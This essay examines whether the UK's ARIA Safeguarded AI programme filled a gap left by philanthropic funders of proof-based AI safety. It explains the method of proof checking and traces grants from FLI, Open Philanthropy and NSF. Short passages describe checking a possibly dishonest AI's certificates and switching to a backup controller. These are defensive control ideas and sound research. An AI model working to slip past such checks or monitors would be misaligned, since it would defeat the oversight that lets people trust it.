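# Did State Funding of Guaranteed-Safe AI Fill a Gap Left by Philanthropic Funders?

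## Guaranteed-safe AI, its funders and the claim in dispute

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which people accept an AI system's output, such as a program or a controller for a machine, only if it comes with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The proof must show that the output meets a stated safety standard within a stated model of the world. In most safety research, researchers instead test a trained AI model, study its inner workings and adjust its behaviour. Since mid-2024 the United Kingdom has funded a programme on the proof-based approach, Safeguarded AI, through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs it with £59 million.

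According to a common account, that programme revived a mathematical style of safety research that philanthropists had once funded and then dropped in favour of experiments. This account combines several claims. Some concern money, and others depend on what "theory" means, a word people in the field use for research with quite different aims.

### How the proof works

Every version of guaranteed-safe AI has the same three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A power grid shows what each of them does. Suppose that a neural network decides, minute by minute, which power stations and batteries should feed a national grid. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, proposed grid balancing as one possible early demonstration. The money at stake is large, since ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3.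 The science is also settled enough to write down. Dalrymple wanted first applications in which the trouble comes from the number of moving parts and not from missing knowledge. (The programme has since turned to cybersecurity first, with energy systems as a later aim.)

The world model describes mathematically how much power the grid's lines can carry, how quickly its generators respond, and how demand and wind vary. It has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can assign probabilities to some things, such as ordinary fluctuations in demand. For others, such as the worst combination of faults the controller will face, they may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities, so the model only lists what is possible.

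The safety specification is a formal statement of what counts as safe. For a power grid, it might require that the frequency stay within a fixed band. Dalrymple gives a subtler example, which limits to one in 10,000 the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. Under that specification, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the AI.

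The verifier is a program that checks proofs. It does not have to find them. The operator switches the controller on only if the verifier accepts a proof of this condition:

> For every starting condition C in I: Pr(the grid reaches an unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p

Here I is the set of all starting conditions the model allows, which is usually infinite, and p is the limit people have agreed on. The probability covers ignorance about chance events, and I covers ignorance about possibilities without odds. The bound has to hold for each starting condition in I, not just on average.

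Nobody can prove such a statement by trying infinitely many starting conditions one after another. Mathematicians have several ways round this, and one that Dalrymple lists is the barrier certificate. In its simplest probabilistic form it is a function B that assigns a number, never negative, to each state of the grid. The verifier has to confirm three facts about it:

- At every permitted starting state, B is at most p.
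- At every unsafe state, B is at least 1.
- From any state that is still safe, the controller's next action leaves the expected value of B no higher than its present value.

To see that the safety condition then follows, suppose we stop tracking B as soon as the grid becomes unsafe, if it ever does. B starts at p or below and on average never rises, so its expected value is still at most p. But B is at least 1 in every history that ends in failure and at least 0 in all the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most p.

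Each of the three facts concerns single states or single steps, so checking a certificate doesn't require following the grid through time and is much easier than finding one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann builds on this difference by having AI systems search for certificates while the checker stays small enough for people to trust. The AI that proposes a certificate need not be honest or even competent, because a bad certificate fails the check.

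There is also a fallback for controllers that are too complicated to certify as a whole. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The proof then has to cover the backup and the switching rule, but not the neural network, which remains a black box.

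### What an evaluation can show

The usual alternative is an evaluation, a test that developers run on a model before they release it. The evaluator chooses a finite set Q of questions or scenarios, samples the model's answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. Dalrymple sets the two rules side by side, and the one for evaluations reads roughly as follows:

> On average over the questions in Q: Pr(the answer is unsafe) ≤ p

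The limit p can be the same in both. What has gone is "for every".

Suppose the grid controller runs through 30,000 independent simulated days without a failure. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000, which resembles the guarantee above but holds only for days that come from the same source as the simulated ones. A pattern of storm and plant failure that the simulator never produces could defeat the controller every time it occurs. The problem is worse with a language model, because users can phrase a request in ways that nobody tried, or build software that calls the model repeatedly in long chains. Dalrymple argues that a clean evaluation is therefore poor evidence that there is no problem, even though an unsafe answer is good evidence that there is one.

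One weakness of the proof is that it covers only the model of the grid. If the engineers left out a type of equipment that trips in a heatwave, the power can still fail even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple proposes that teams audit the models and that software watch for readings the model rules out. Critics doubt this would be enough outside well-defined engineering problems, and a funder who shared their doubts would have had a reason not to fund the work.

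### Four kinds of "theory"

Theory-heavy safety work here means research that mainly produces definitions, theorems or formal languages rather than experiments on trained models. At least four kinds of work fit this definition.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, agency and reasoning, with the aim of aligning very capable AI. A typical question is how an agent could rewrite itself and be sure of keeping its goals. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025), a researcher in the area, found it hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant, since the powerful agents being studied do not exist yet. Altair compared the subject to the theory of computation, much of which a person could work out by thought alone after grasping the idea of a computing machine. One reader replied that computation may be a rare case of an idea that formalises neatly, and that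 theories of agents can be tested on humans and present-day AI models. Either way, the research has a long horizon and few checks along the way, and a funder has to decide how much of that to tolerate.

Other alignment theory stays closer to AI as companies now build it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes two examples, asymptotic guarantees and heuristic explanations. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety procedure, such as a debate between two AIs in front of a judge, would work in the limit, given good enough human data, enough training and a large enough network. Supporters of this approach worry that formal verification may be too hard, and they offer it partly as a substitute for the kind of proof in the grid example. Researchers working on heuristic explanations try to predict a network's rare and extreme outputs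 from its structure, at least as accurately as they could by sampling.

Formal verification of software is much older and need not involve AI. Its practitioners prove that a program has a stated property in every case their model covers. Their best-known success is probably seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, engineers put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann recounts that the components withstood professional attackers' attempts to break them. The drawback has been the labour of writing proofs, which rose steeply with the size of the program.

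Systems that contain neural networks are even harder to verify. A network consists of a great many learned numbers rather than lines of code that a person can reason through, and in a power grid or an aircraft it acts on physical quantities that vary continuously. Ammann concedes that it may not be possible to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The alternative is to train a second network to serve as the certificate, as B did above, and then check it.

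Guaranteed-safe AI depends mostly on this last kind of work when it certifies a neural controller. It also uses software verification, both for ordinary code that an AI has written and for the proof checker, which must be fully trusted. It takes little from other alignment theory because its proofs concern a finished system in a modelled environment, not the training method that produced it.

Guaranteed-safe AI has a slight link to agent foundations. One open problem in Dalrymple's thesis is how to combine probabilities with possibilities that have no probabilities attached. Computer scientists had found a suitable mathematical structure, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently found much the same one while working out how an idealised agent should reason about a world that contains it. Kosoy's wider project, the learning-theoretic agenda, is an attempt to develop a mathematical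 theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs, so it counts here as agent foundations, although Arb Research lists it under a separate heading.

Much of the mathematics in the thesis belongs to none of the four. Dalrymple wanted a common language for writing models of grids, epidemics and supply chains and joining them together, and looked for it in category theory, the abstract study of structures and the relations between them. A formal language is a theoretical product by the definition above, but few people would have called this safety research before someone proposed using it for safety.

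How research is labelled therefore affects any count of its funding. Arb Research puts guaranteed-safe AI under "Safety by construction", separate from "Theory", which includes agent foundations, asymptotic guarantees and heuristic explanations. A count of spending on "theory" using those categories would leave out most of what ARIA set out to fund.

### Who pays for safety research

Money for AI safety comes from philanthropists, governments and AI companies. Philanthropists make grants to researchers and non-profit groups, and the largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments fund work through public bodies, which in Britain include the AI Security Institute, which tests models and supports alignment research, and ARIA, whose stated purpose is to back breakthroughs that would be unlikely without its intervention. AI companies employ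 their own safety teams, which Arb Research estimated at less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

Arb Research's review lists ARIA as a funder of guaranteed-safe AI alongside Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another philanthropic source) and others, so by 2025 the state was not the field's only funder. Arb Research guesses that between 10 and 100 people worked on the approach full time, a range too wide to show whether the field was thriving or tiny. The review is useful for identifying funders, but it does not list how much each one gave and cannot show which of them mattered. Its compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and Coefficient Giving paid for the work.

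### The claim in six premises

Spelled out, the account of ARIA as rescuer of an abandoned field has six premises:

1. Philanthropists once funded this work.
2. They moved away from it, and did not merely let it become a smaller share of a growing budget.
3. Their departure left a gap, meaning work that was worth its cost and went unfunded. Work that funders considered and judged not worth its cost does not count.
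4. The state then funded the same kind of work.
5. The state's money was additional: the field received more than it would have received without the programme.
6. The result is real diversification, so that the field depends less on the money and judgement of any one funder.

The conclusion that ARIA filled a gap left by philanthropists depends on the first five premises. If premise 5 is false, for instance because other funders withdrew as much as ARIA put in, the field has no more funding than it would have had without ARIA. Premise 6 describes a further benefit. ARIA would still have filled the gap if premise 6 were false, say because researchers had exchanged dependence on one foundation for dependence on one agency.

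The more modest conclusion that ARIA filled a gap of some kind does not depend on premises 1 and 2. If no philanthropist ever funded guaranteed-safe AI on any scale, then none abandoned it, but it may still have been worth funding. ARIA's own case for the programme is of this kind. In 2024 the agency stated that very little research money had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety, which would be true whether funders had left the field or never entered it. Dalrymple's explanation was that people commonly thought the standard impossible or impracticable. If funders were among them and had considered the question carefully, then premise 3 is doubtful, even though the shortage of money was real.

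Diversification depends less on the other premises than it seems to. Suppose a foundation is a field's only funder, giving £10 million a year, and cuts this to £5 million when the state offers the other £5 million. The field now has two funders but the same total funding, so premise 6 may hold even where premise 5 fails.

The word "theory" can mislead readers most in premise 4. Suppose philanthropists had paid for agent foundations, and ARIA then paid for modelling languages and the verification of neural controllers. Someone could truthfully say that philanthropists once funded theory but stopped, and that the state now funds theory. But the state would have started something new, and the researchers who had lost their grants would still be without them.

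## What philanthropists paid for before the state programme

The earliest evidence that philanthropists paid for this kind of work comes from a 2015 grants competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

### The 2015 competition

After the institute held a conference in January 2015, Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied to the first round. The institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

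The institute listed every award in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The awards total $6,704,830, slightly less than the institute's headline figure of $7.1 million. Three of the 37 projects were on formal verification.

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for the project closest to guaranteed-safe AI. Platzer had built KeYmaera, a tool for proving the safety of computer-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. An engineer describes the machine's motion and its control program in one mathematical model, states what must never happen, and uses the tool to prove that it never does. KeYmaera had already helped to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but the proofs took a lot of work. Platzer proposed to reduce that work and to extend the method to systems with more AI. The method combined a model, a safety requirement and a proof checker,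 the same three parts that Dalrymple would ask for nine years later. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists among the results a paper by Fulton and Platzer on proof certificates that a separate program could check.

Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 to verify ordinary software that updates an AI system's beliefs when new observations come in. Aiken wanted a formal proof that each program obeyed the laws of probability. Tests are poor at catching mistakes in such programs, because one with a mathematical error may still give plausible answers.

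The smallest of the three awards, $36,750, went to Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, who wanted to apply the tools of verification to a problem in agent foundations. The problem concerns an AI that rewrites itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to trust that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. But if the successor's proof system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency, so the AI can't prove that a successor using the same system is trustworthy. Other researchers had worked out partial solutions on paper, and Kumar proposed to build toy agents that used them.

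The three awards come to $337,563, or 5% of the total. A looser count would include the $250,000 for Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who wanted methods of reasoning under uncertainty with certificates of their accuracy, and would raise the share to just under 9%. By comparison, a policy research centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford received $1.5 million. The institute also gave $196,650, almost as much as Platzer's award, to a Swiss team led by Bas Steunebrink that argued against relying on proofs at all. The team thought that proofs rested on unrealistic assumptions and ran into the paradoxes Kumar was studying, and preferred to let a machine change itself in small steps and test each one.

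It's hard to know what the 5% reflects, because Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals. The panel may have disliked verification, or few people who worked on it may have applied. Open Philanthropy itself named several directions as promising, though with low confidence, including transparency, robustness to changed circumstances, calibrated uncertainty and forecasting, but not verification. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped to create Open Philanthropy, did mention Ermon's project in a footnote to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), but as an example of calibrated uncertainty.

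A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what the competition had achieved. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that the funder might have supported them directly.

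Open Philanthropy judged its marginal effect on these wider benefits "probably relatively small", because the competition would have gone ahead without its money. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, and some of those might have gone ahead anyway if the institute had trimmed the other grants. Six of the eight had gone fairly well by the time of the review.

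The review also left Open Philanthropy more worried about researchers who present work they would have done anyway as safety research. The review mostly avoided naming projects, and nothing suggests that this concern was about Platzer or Aiken. Still, verification is an old discipline with its own customers, and Platzer was extending a tool that engineers already used, so a funder with this worry would find it hard to tell what its money had changed.

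The sums were also small for their recipients. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. Platzer's award, spread over three years, would have paid for roughly one graduate student.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

The same competition gave $250,000 to Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose main research programme was agent foundations. In this case, much larger grants followed.

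In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Before deciding, it reviewed MIRI's research unusually thoroughly. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed the ones written up as papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

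Those impressions were mostly unfavourable. The funder described the five results as what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

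MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. But a funder would then have had very little evidence for judging progress, and Open Philanthropy reported that it could find no compelling alternative to the reviews.

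One paper, by Fallenstein and Kumar, did impress its outside reviewer, who thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. It was about getting a theorem prover to reason about its own logic. Of the five results, it was the closest to formal verification, and Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone qualified to assess it.

Open Philanthropy decided against the larger sum and gave MIRI $500,000. It thought its own assessment might be mistaken, since few people were clearly qualified to make one, and that MIRI was less likely than most groups to find money elsewhere. It also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches and would look for ways those approaches could fail. The grant partly recognised past work, because MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI the right values when almost nobody else did.

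A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it attributed the increase largely to one very positive review, by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher, of "logical induction", a MIRI method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. On the balance of the advice it received, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, but it now saw a chance worth taking seriously that the work would prove extremely valuable.

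Two more grants followed, $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, each for two years. Open Philanthropy left the size of each to the combined judgement of a committee and wrote both times that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The grants had grown fifteenfold in four years, although the funder's published opinion of the research had improved only a little. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received, and about $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had joined Open Philanthropy as a partner. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years.

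Open Philanthropy spent at most $14.6 million on agent foundations at MIRI, the total of these four grants. All four were for general support, so they could also fund the machine learning research programme that MIRI pursued from 2016. MIRI also planned to spend part of the money on support staff, workshops and internships. Philanthropists as a whole may have spent more on agent foundations, since MIRI always had other donors and had an income of $1.6 million in 2015, before Open Philanthropy gave it any general support.

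### Safety guarantees and the National Science Foundation

Philanthropists helped to pay for research on safety guarantees in the United States the year before Dalrymple published the thesis behind the ARIA programme. In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme worth $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this and described the aim as finding ways to "guarantee the safety" of machine learning systems.

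NSF started from the concern that a fixed set of tests gives little assurance about new conditions, much as Dalrymple would later argue about evaluations. It therefore required applicants to define safety precisely, identify the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold, and provide a way to establish how far the system met the definition. These requirements correspond to the safety specification, the world model and, more loosely, the verifier.

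The last correspondence is loose because NSF did not require proof. It warned that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible", and it accepted mathematical proof, analysis backed by experiments, or both. A team could systematically generate test data from realistic but pessimistic conditions and show that the system stayed safe on those. For the grid controller, that would mean showing safety on a carefully chosen set of difficult simulated days rather than for every possible input. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

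Supporters could therefore describe the programme in quite different ways. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, the post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* welcomed it as money for "empirical AI safety research". According to the post, the announcement followed a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's support was essential. If it was, $5 million of private money brought in $15 million of public money.

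The first awards are a better guide than either label. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, and judging by its short summaries, about six of them aimed at proofs or mathematical guarantees. For example, researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University aimed to make it possible to verify autonomous systems in uncertain environments. A group at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina worked on a version of Simplex, engineers' name for the kind of backup controller that Dalrymple later proposed.

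Three other projects look clearly empirical. One tests self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios that might make it fail. Another, at Virginia Tech and Berkeley, deals with power systems, but NSF's summary mentions only rigorous stress tests and no proofs. The remaining two projects concern ways to monitor a system while it runs and could involve either empirical evidence or proofs.

NSF did not give the size of each award in its announcement. If the awards were equal and the later ones were similar, Open Philanthropy's $5 million paid for about $2.7 million of work on guarantees. This crude estimate is about eight times what the 2015 competition spent on verification. The funding also fits badly with the idea that philanthropists were withdrawing, since NSF's second deadline for proposals fell in January 2024, only months before Safeguarded AI got under way.

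### Robustness grants and certificates

Open Philanthropy also supported research on adversarial robustness, some of which overlaps with verification. An adversarial attack causes a neural network to make a mistake by changing its input slightly, for example by altering a photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice. Researchers often defend a network by training it on such attacks and then testing it against the strongest ones they know, but someone may later invent an attack that defeats the defence.

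A robustness certificate removes that worry for changes up to a stated size. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, showed how to compute one for a small network. Take a picture x, and let m(x′) measure how strongly the network prefers a wrong label to the right one when it sees an altered picture x′. An attack succeeds if m(x′) is above zero for some x′ in which no pixel has changed by more than a limit ε. Finding the most damaging x′ is usually too hard. The researchers instead solved an easier problem, whose answer U(x) may be too high but is never too low:

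> For every x′ within ε of x: m(x′) ≤ U(x)

If U(x) is below zero, no attack of that size can work on the picture, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and certified that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error rate above 35%. The network had only one hidden layer and the error bound was high, so the result was far from what certifying a power grid would require.

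Both funders had links to these researchers. Liang held a 2015 award of $255,160 from the Future of Life Institute for work on failure detection and robustness, and Steinhardt was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. These links don't establish that either funder paid for the certificate.

Open Philanthropy made at least seven grants for robustness, totalling $3.8 million. The largest, $1,430,000, went to Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is listed on the website of Good Ventures, a foundation that helped to create Open Philanthropy. Three went to Wieland Brendel ($590,000), Matthias Bethge ($575,000) and Matthias Hein ($300,000) at the University of Tübingen. Three more went to Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford ($330,792), Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon ($330,000) and Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz ($265,000).

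The published grant descriptions are a sentence or two long and contain no mention of certificates or proofs. Hein and Kolter have both done well-known work on provable defences, so some of the $630,000 they together received may have gone to verification in the strict sense. Most of the rest probably paid for experiments.

The word "verification" in a grant's description is not enough either. In *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*, Open Philanthropy describes a $540,000 contract from February 2020 for a policy report on the "test, evaluation, verification, and validation" of deep learning at the US Department of Defense. Engineers use that phrase for every kind of check on a product.

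### The sums by kind of work

The table sorts these grants by the four kinds of theory-heavy work. Hardly any funded other alignment theory, though two awards from 2015 come close. Stuart Russell of Berkeley planned a mathematical framework for studying how well a machine's goals match a person's, along with experiments. Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, wanted to design AI systems that behave as a human operator would have chosen if asked.

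| Kind of work | Recipient and purpose | Funder and year | Amount | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI, Fallenstein's project | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $250,000 | Clear |
| Agent foundations | MIRI, general support | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | $500,000 | In part; covers other work too |
| Agent foundations | MIRI, general support | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $3,750,000 | In part; covers other work too |
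| Agent foundations | MIRI, general support | Open Philanthropy, 2019 | $2,652,500 | In part; covers other work too |
| Agent foundations | MIRI, general support | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | $7,703,750 | In part; covers other work too |
| Other alignment theory | Russell, value alignment | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $342,727 | In part; includes experiments |
| Other alignment theory | Christiano, human oversight | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $50,000 | In part; aims at practical designs |
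| Formal verification of software | Aiken, probabilistic programs | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $100,813 | Clear |
| Formal verification of software | Kumar, self-modifying agents | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $36,750 | Clear in method; the problem is from agent foundations |
| Verification of systems containing AI | Platzer, machines that interact with the physical world | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $200,000 | Clear |
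| Verification of systems containing AI | Ermon, certificates of accuracy | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $250,000 | Borderline |
| Verification of systems containing AI | Seven robustness grants | Open Philanthropy, various dates | $3,820,792 | Doubtful; mostly experiments |
| Verification of systems containing AI | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Open Philanthropy, programme of 2023 | $5,000,000 | Perhaps half |

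Only three grants, all from 2015, clearly funded verification, and they total $337,563. MIRI's grants in the table total $14.9 million, or 44 times as much. Even if only a quarter of that went to agent foundations, that work would still have received 11 times as much as the three verification grants.

A more generous count of philanthropists' past support for verification would include Ermon's award, all the robustness grants and the whole contribution to NSF. The total would be $9.4 million, still well below what MIRI received. More than half of the $9.4 million went to the NSF programme of 2023, when Open Philanthropy was funding safety guarantees rather than withdrawing from them.

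This count may leave out some support for verification. A university group could have spent part of a general grant on proofs with no public record of it, and small donors rarely publish what they fund. But the hidden grants would have to be many times larger than the visible ones for verification to look like a field that philanthropists had built up and could then abandon. ARIA's £59 million is more than a hundred times the value of the clear cases.

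The word "left" therefore doesn't fit formal verification, where philanthropists paid for a few small projects in 2015 and helped to fund a broader programme on guarantees in 2023. They did support agent foundations for years, on a scale that mattered to the field, so premise 1 is true of that work. But agent foundations is only slightly linked to guaranteed-safe AI, so a funder who stopped supporting it would not have been withdrawing from guaranteed-safe AI.

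## Whether philanthropic funders moved away from theory

Whether Open Philanthropy moved away from theory depends on the measure used, because its budget, its mix of grants and its published requests did not all move in the same direction. Its largest grant to MIRI, made in 2020, was meant to last two years. Before the grant ran out, the foundation published an open call for alignment research that listed no theoretical topics, which suggests a shift away from theory.

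### Three meanings of "shift"

A funder can shift away from theory by spending less on it, giving it a smaller share of the budget, or asking researchers for something else.

A foundation can spend more on theory even as theory's share of its budget falls. Suppose it spends $20 million a year on AI safety, including $4 million on theory. Five years later it spends $120 million a year, including $6 million on theory. Theory's share has dropped from 20% to 5%, but theorists receive 50% more money. Funding for theory rises whenever the budget grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks, and here the budget grew sixfold while the share shrank fourfold.

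A foundation can request proposals only for experiments and still support theorists through grants that it considers one at a time, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. Its requests still influence research, because researchers choose projects partly by what they expect someone to pay for.

Premise 2, that philanthropists moved away from this work, is about the amount of funding. A change in requests could help explain a fall in funding, but it doesn't show that funding fell.

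### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy drafted the call in 2021 and took proposals until January 2022. It wanted projects that worked with deep learning systems, and applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* lists four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as an AI system that earns a high score in a way its designers never intended
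- better ways of training AI on human feedback when people can't easily judge its work
- interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations
- truthful and honest AI

Open Philanthropy chose research directions for the scenarios that concerned it, in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. It did not argue against theory. A footnote mentions another possible approach, which would use a system's internals or training set-up to argue that its objectives will stay acceptable as it grows more capable. Some alignment theory fits that description, but it lay outside the call's focus.

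Open Philanthropy posted the draft call for comment on the Alignment Forum in August 2021. One researcher asked whether a later call would cover work that applied equally well to deep learning and to other kinds of AI, and guessed that much useful research of that sort was underfunded. Open Philanthropy replied that the call was an experiment and that it welcomed suggestions for future ones. It said it would also consider broader proposals within the four directions, but would judge them by how well they addressed the problems of deep learning. Proposals in agent foundations, which studies agents regardless of how they are built, would have had difficulty meeting that criterion.

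The call led to $15.7 million in grants, according to a figure Open Philanthropy updated in March 2024. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $16.6 million by May 2025. It lists 24 researchers: eight under truthful AI, seven under human feedback, six under interpretability, two under measuring risks and one under "other". Theory had no heading of its own, though some of the projects may have included it. David McAllester, for example, listed under measuring risks, is known for mathematical results about learning.

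Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough, for work in 21 research areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It starred eight of these areas as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar. Two of the 21 areas are plainly theoretical, and two more could include theoretical work.

| Research area | What it covers | Open Philanthropy's marking | Kind of theory |
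|---|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Using a model's internals to estimate the probability of a very rare output | Favourite | Other alignment theory |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Explaining which solutions training tends to favour, and when models generalise badly | None | Other alignment theory |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Arguments about AI risk, and foundational research on agency | High bar | Partly agent foundations |
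| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Entirely new technical approaches | High bar | Any, or none |

The starred area illustrates the kind of theory the foundation wanted. Suppose a language model produces some disastrous output once in a billion conversations. An evaluator who samples a million conversations will miss it 999 times out of 1,000, but a model with enough users will produce it regularly. Researchers in this area therefore look at the numbers inside the network. They might fit a probability distribution to those numbers and calculate how often the numbers would fall in the region that leads to the bad output. In its guide to the 21 areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy preferred projects that first tried such methods on events common enough to count directly, so that researchers could check the answers.

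This addresses the same weakness of testing that worried Dalrymple, but it estimates how often a model misbehaves on average over a specified range of inputs rather than giving a bound that holds for every case.

Formal verification is not among the 21 areas. A researcher in guaranteed-safe AI could still have applied, since the foundation expected to fund some work outside its list, but it gave priority to listed work. The list did include agent foundations, under conceptual clarity, though the foundation advised anyone with another option to take that instead.

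Open Philanthropy asked for more theory in its 2025 call than in its 2021 call. If it had split the $40 million evenly among the 21 areas, which it did not plan to do, the two clearly theoretical ones would together have received $3.8 million, almost exactly what the 2020 grant gave MIRI per year.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The most direct evidence about payments comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong around the start of November 2024. The analyst downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants on AI risk, excluded those for policy, and sorted the rest by research area. The analyst then grouped the areas into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding (training and recruiting researchers), and other. The work took a few hours. The analyst classified most grants by name alone and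 warned that there were definitely errors.

Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of technical safety grants so far that year, and 68% of the money, about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. Everything else had shrunk quickly:

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The fall from 2022 to 2024 is 83%. The projection seems to be simple scaling, since 32% of $28 million is about $9 million over ten months, which becomes $10.8 million over twelve.

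An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the 2024 figure was incomplete because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the foundation's website. The $28 million was therefore a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with the totals for earlier years. Another reader added that the foundation paid for much of its fieldbuilding through a separate programme, which the analyst had not counted.

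The first objection is correct, but the fall in 2024 is probably real, even if 83% overstates it. To bring spending outside evaluations back to its 2023 level, the missing grants would have had to total about $33 million, more than everything then listed for the year.

It is much less clear that funding for theory fell with the rest, because the yearly totals combine theory with interpretability, robustness, fieldbuilding and several other categories. Theory received at most about $9 million of the grants listed for 2024, but it may have received less than that in 2022 too, so its funding could have held steady or even risen.

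Sorting grants by name is also least reliable for theory. Open Philanthropy called its grants to MIRI "general support", which doesn't show what research they funded. Its $5 million contribution to the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems paid for both proofs and experiments. Annual totals make funding look erratic when a field depends on a few large grants. The 2020 grant to MIRI would show up as $7.7 million in one year and nothing in the next, although MIRI was spending the money in both.

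The analysis establishes that in 2024 philanthropic money went overwhelmingly to evaluations, leaving interpretability to compete with theory and other areas for the rest. This contradicts the common account that philanthropists abandoned theory for experiments and interpretability. Most of the evaluation grants were connected with a single call for benchmarks of language models.

The analyst thought funding evaluations was a poor use of money because they might reveal when dangerous AI systems had arrived but not prevent anyone from building them or prompt anyone to act. The Open Philanthropy staff member disagreed, arguing that people may put more effort into safeguards, especially costly ones, if they can see what a model can do and how fast its abilities are growing. This argument supports funding evaluations but doesn't address theory.

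Part of the slump came from a lack of staff. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before the 2025 call that a shortage of grantmakers had held them back for a year or two. The foundation had trouble hiring people with the technical background for the job. He added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. An understaffed funder may well prefer work it can assess quickly without having decided that theory is no longer worth funding.

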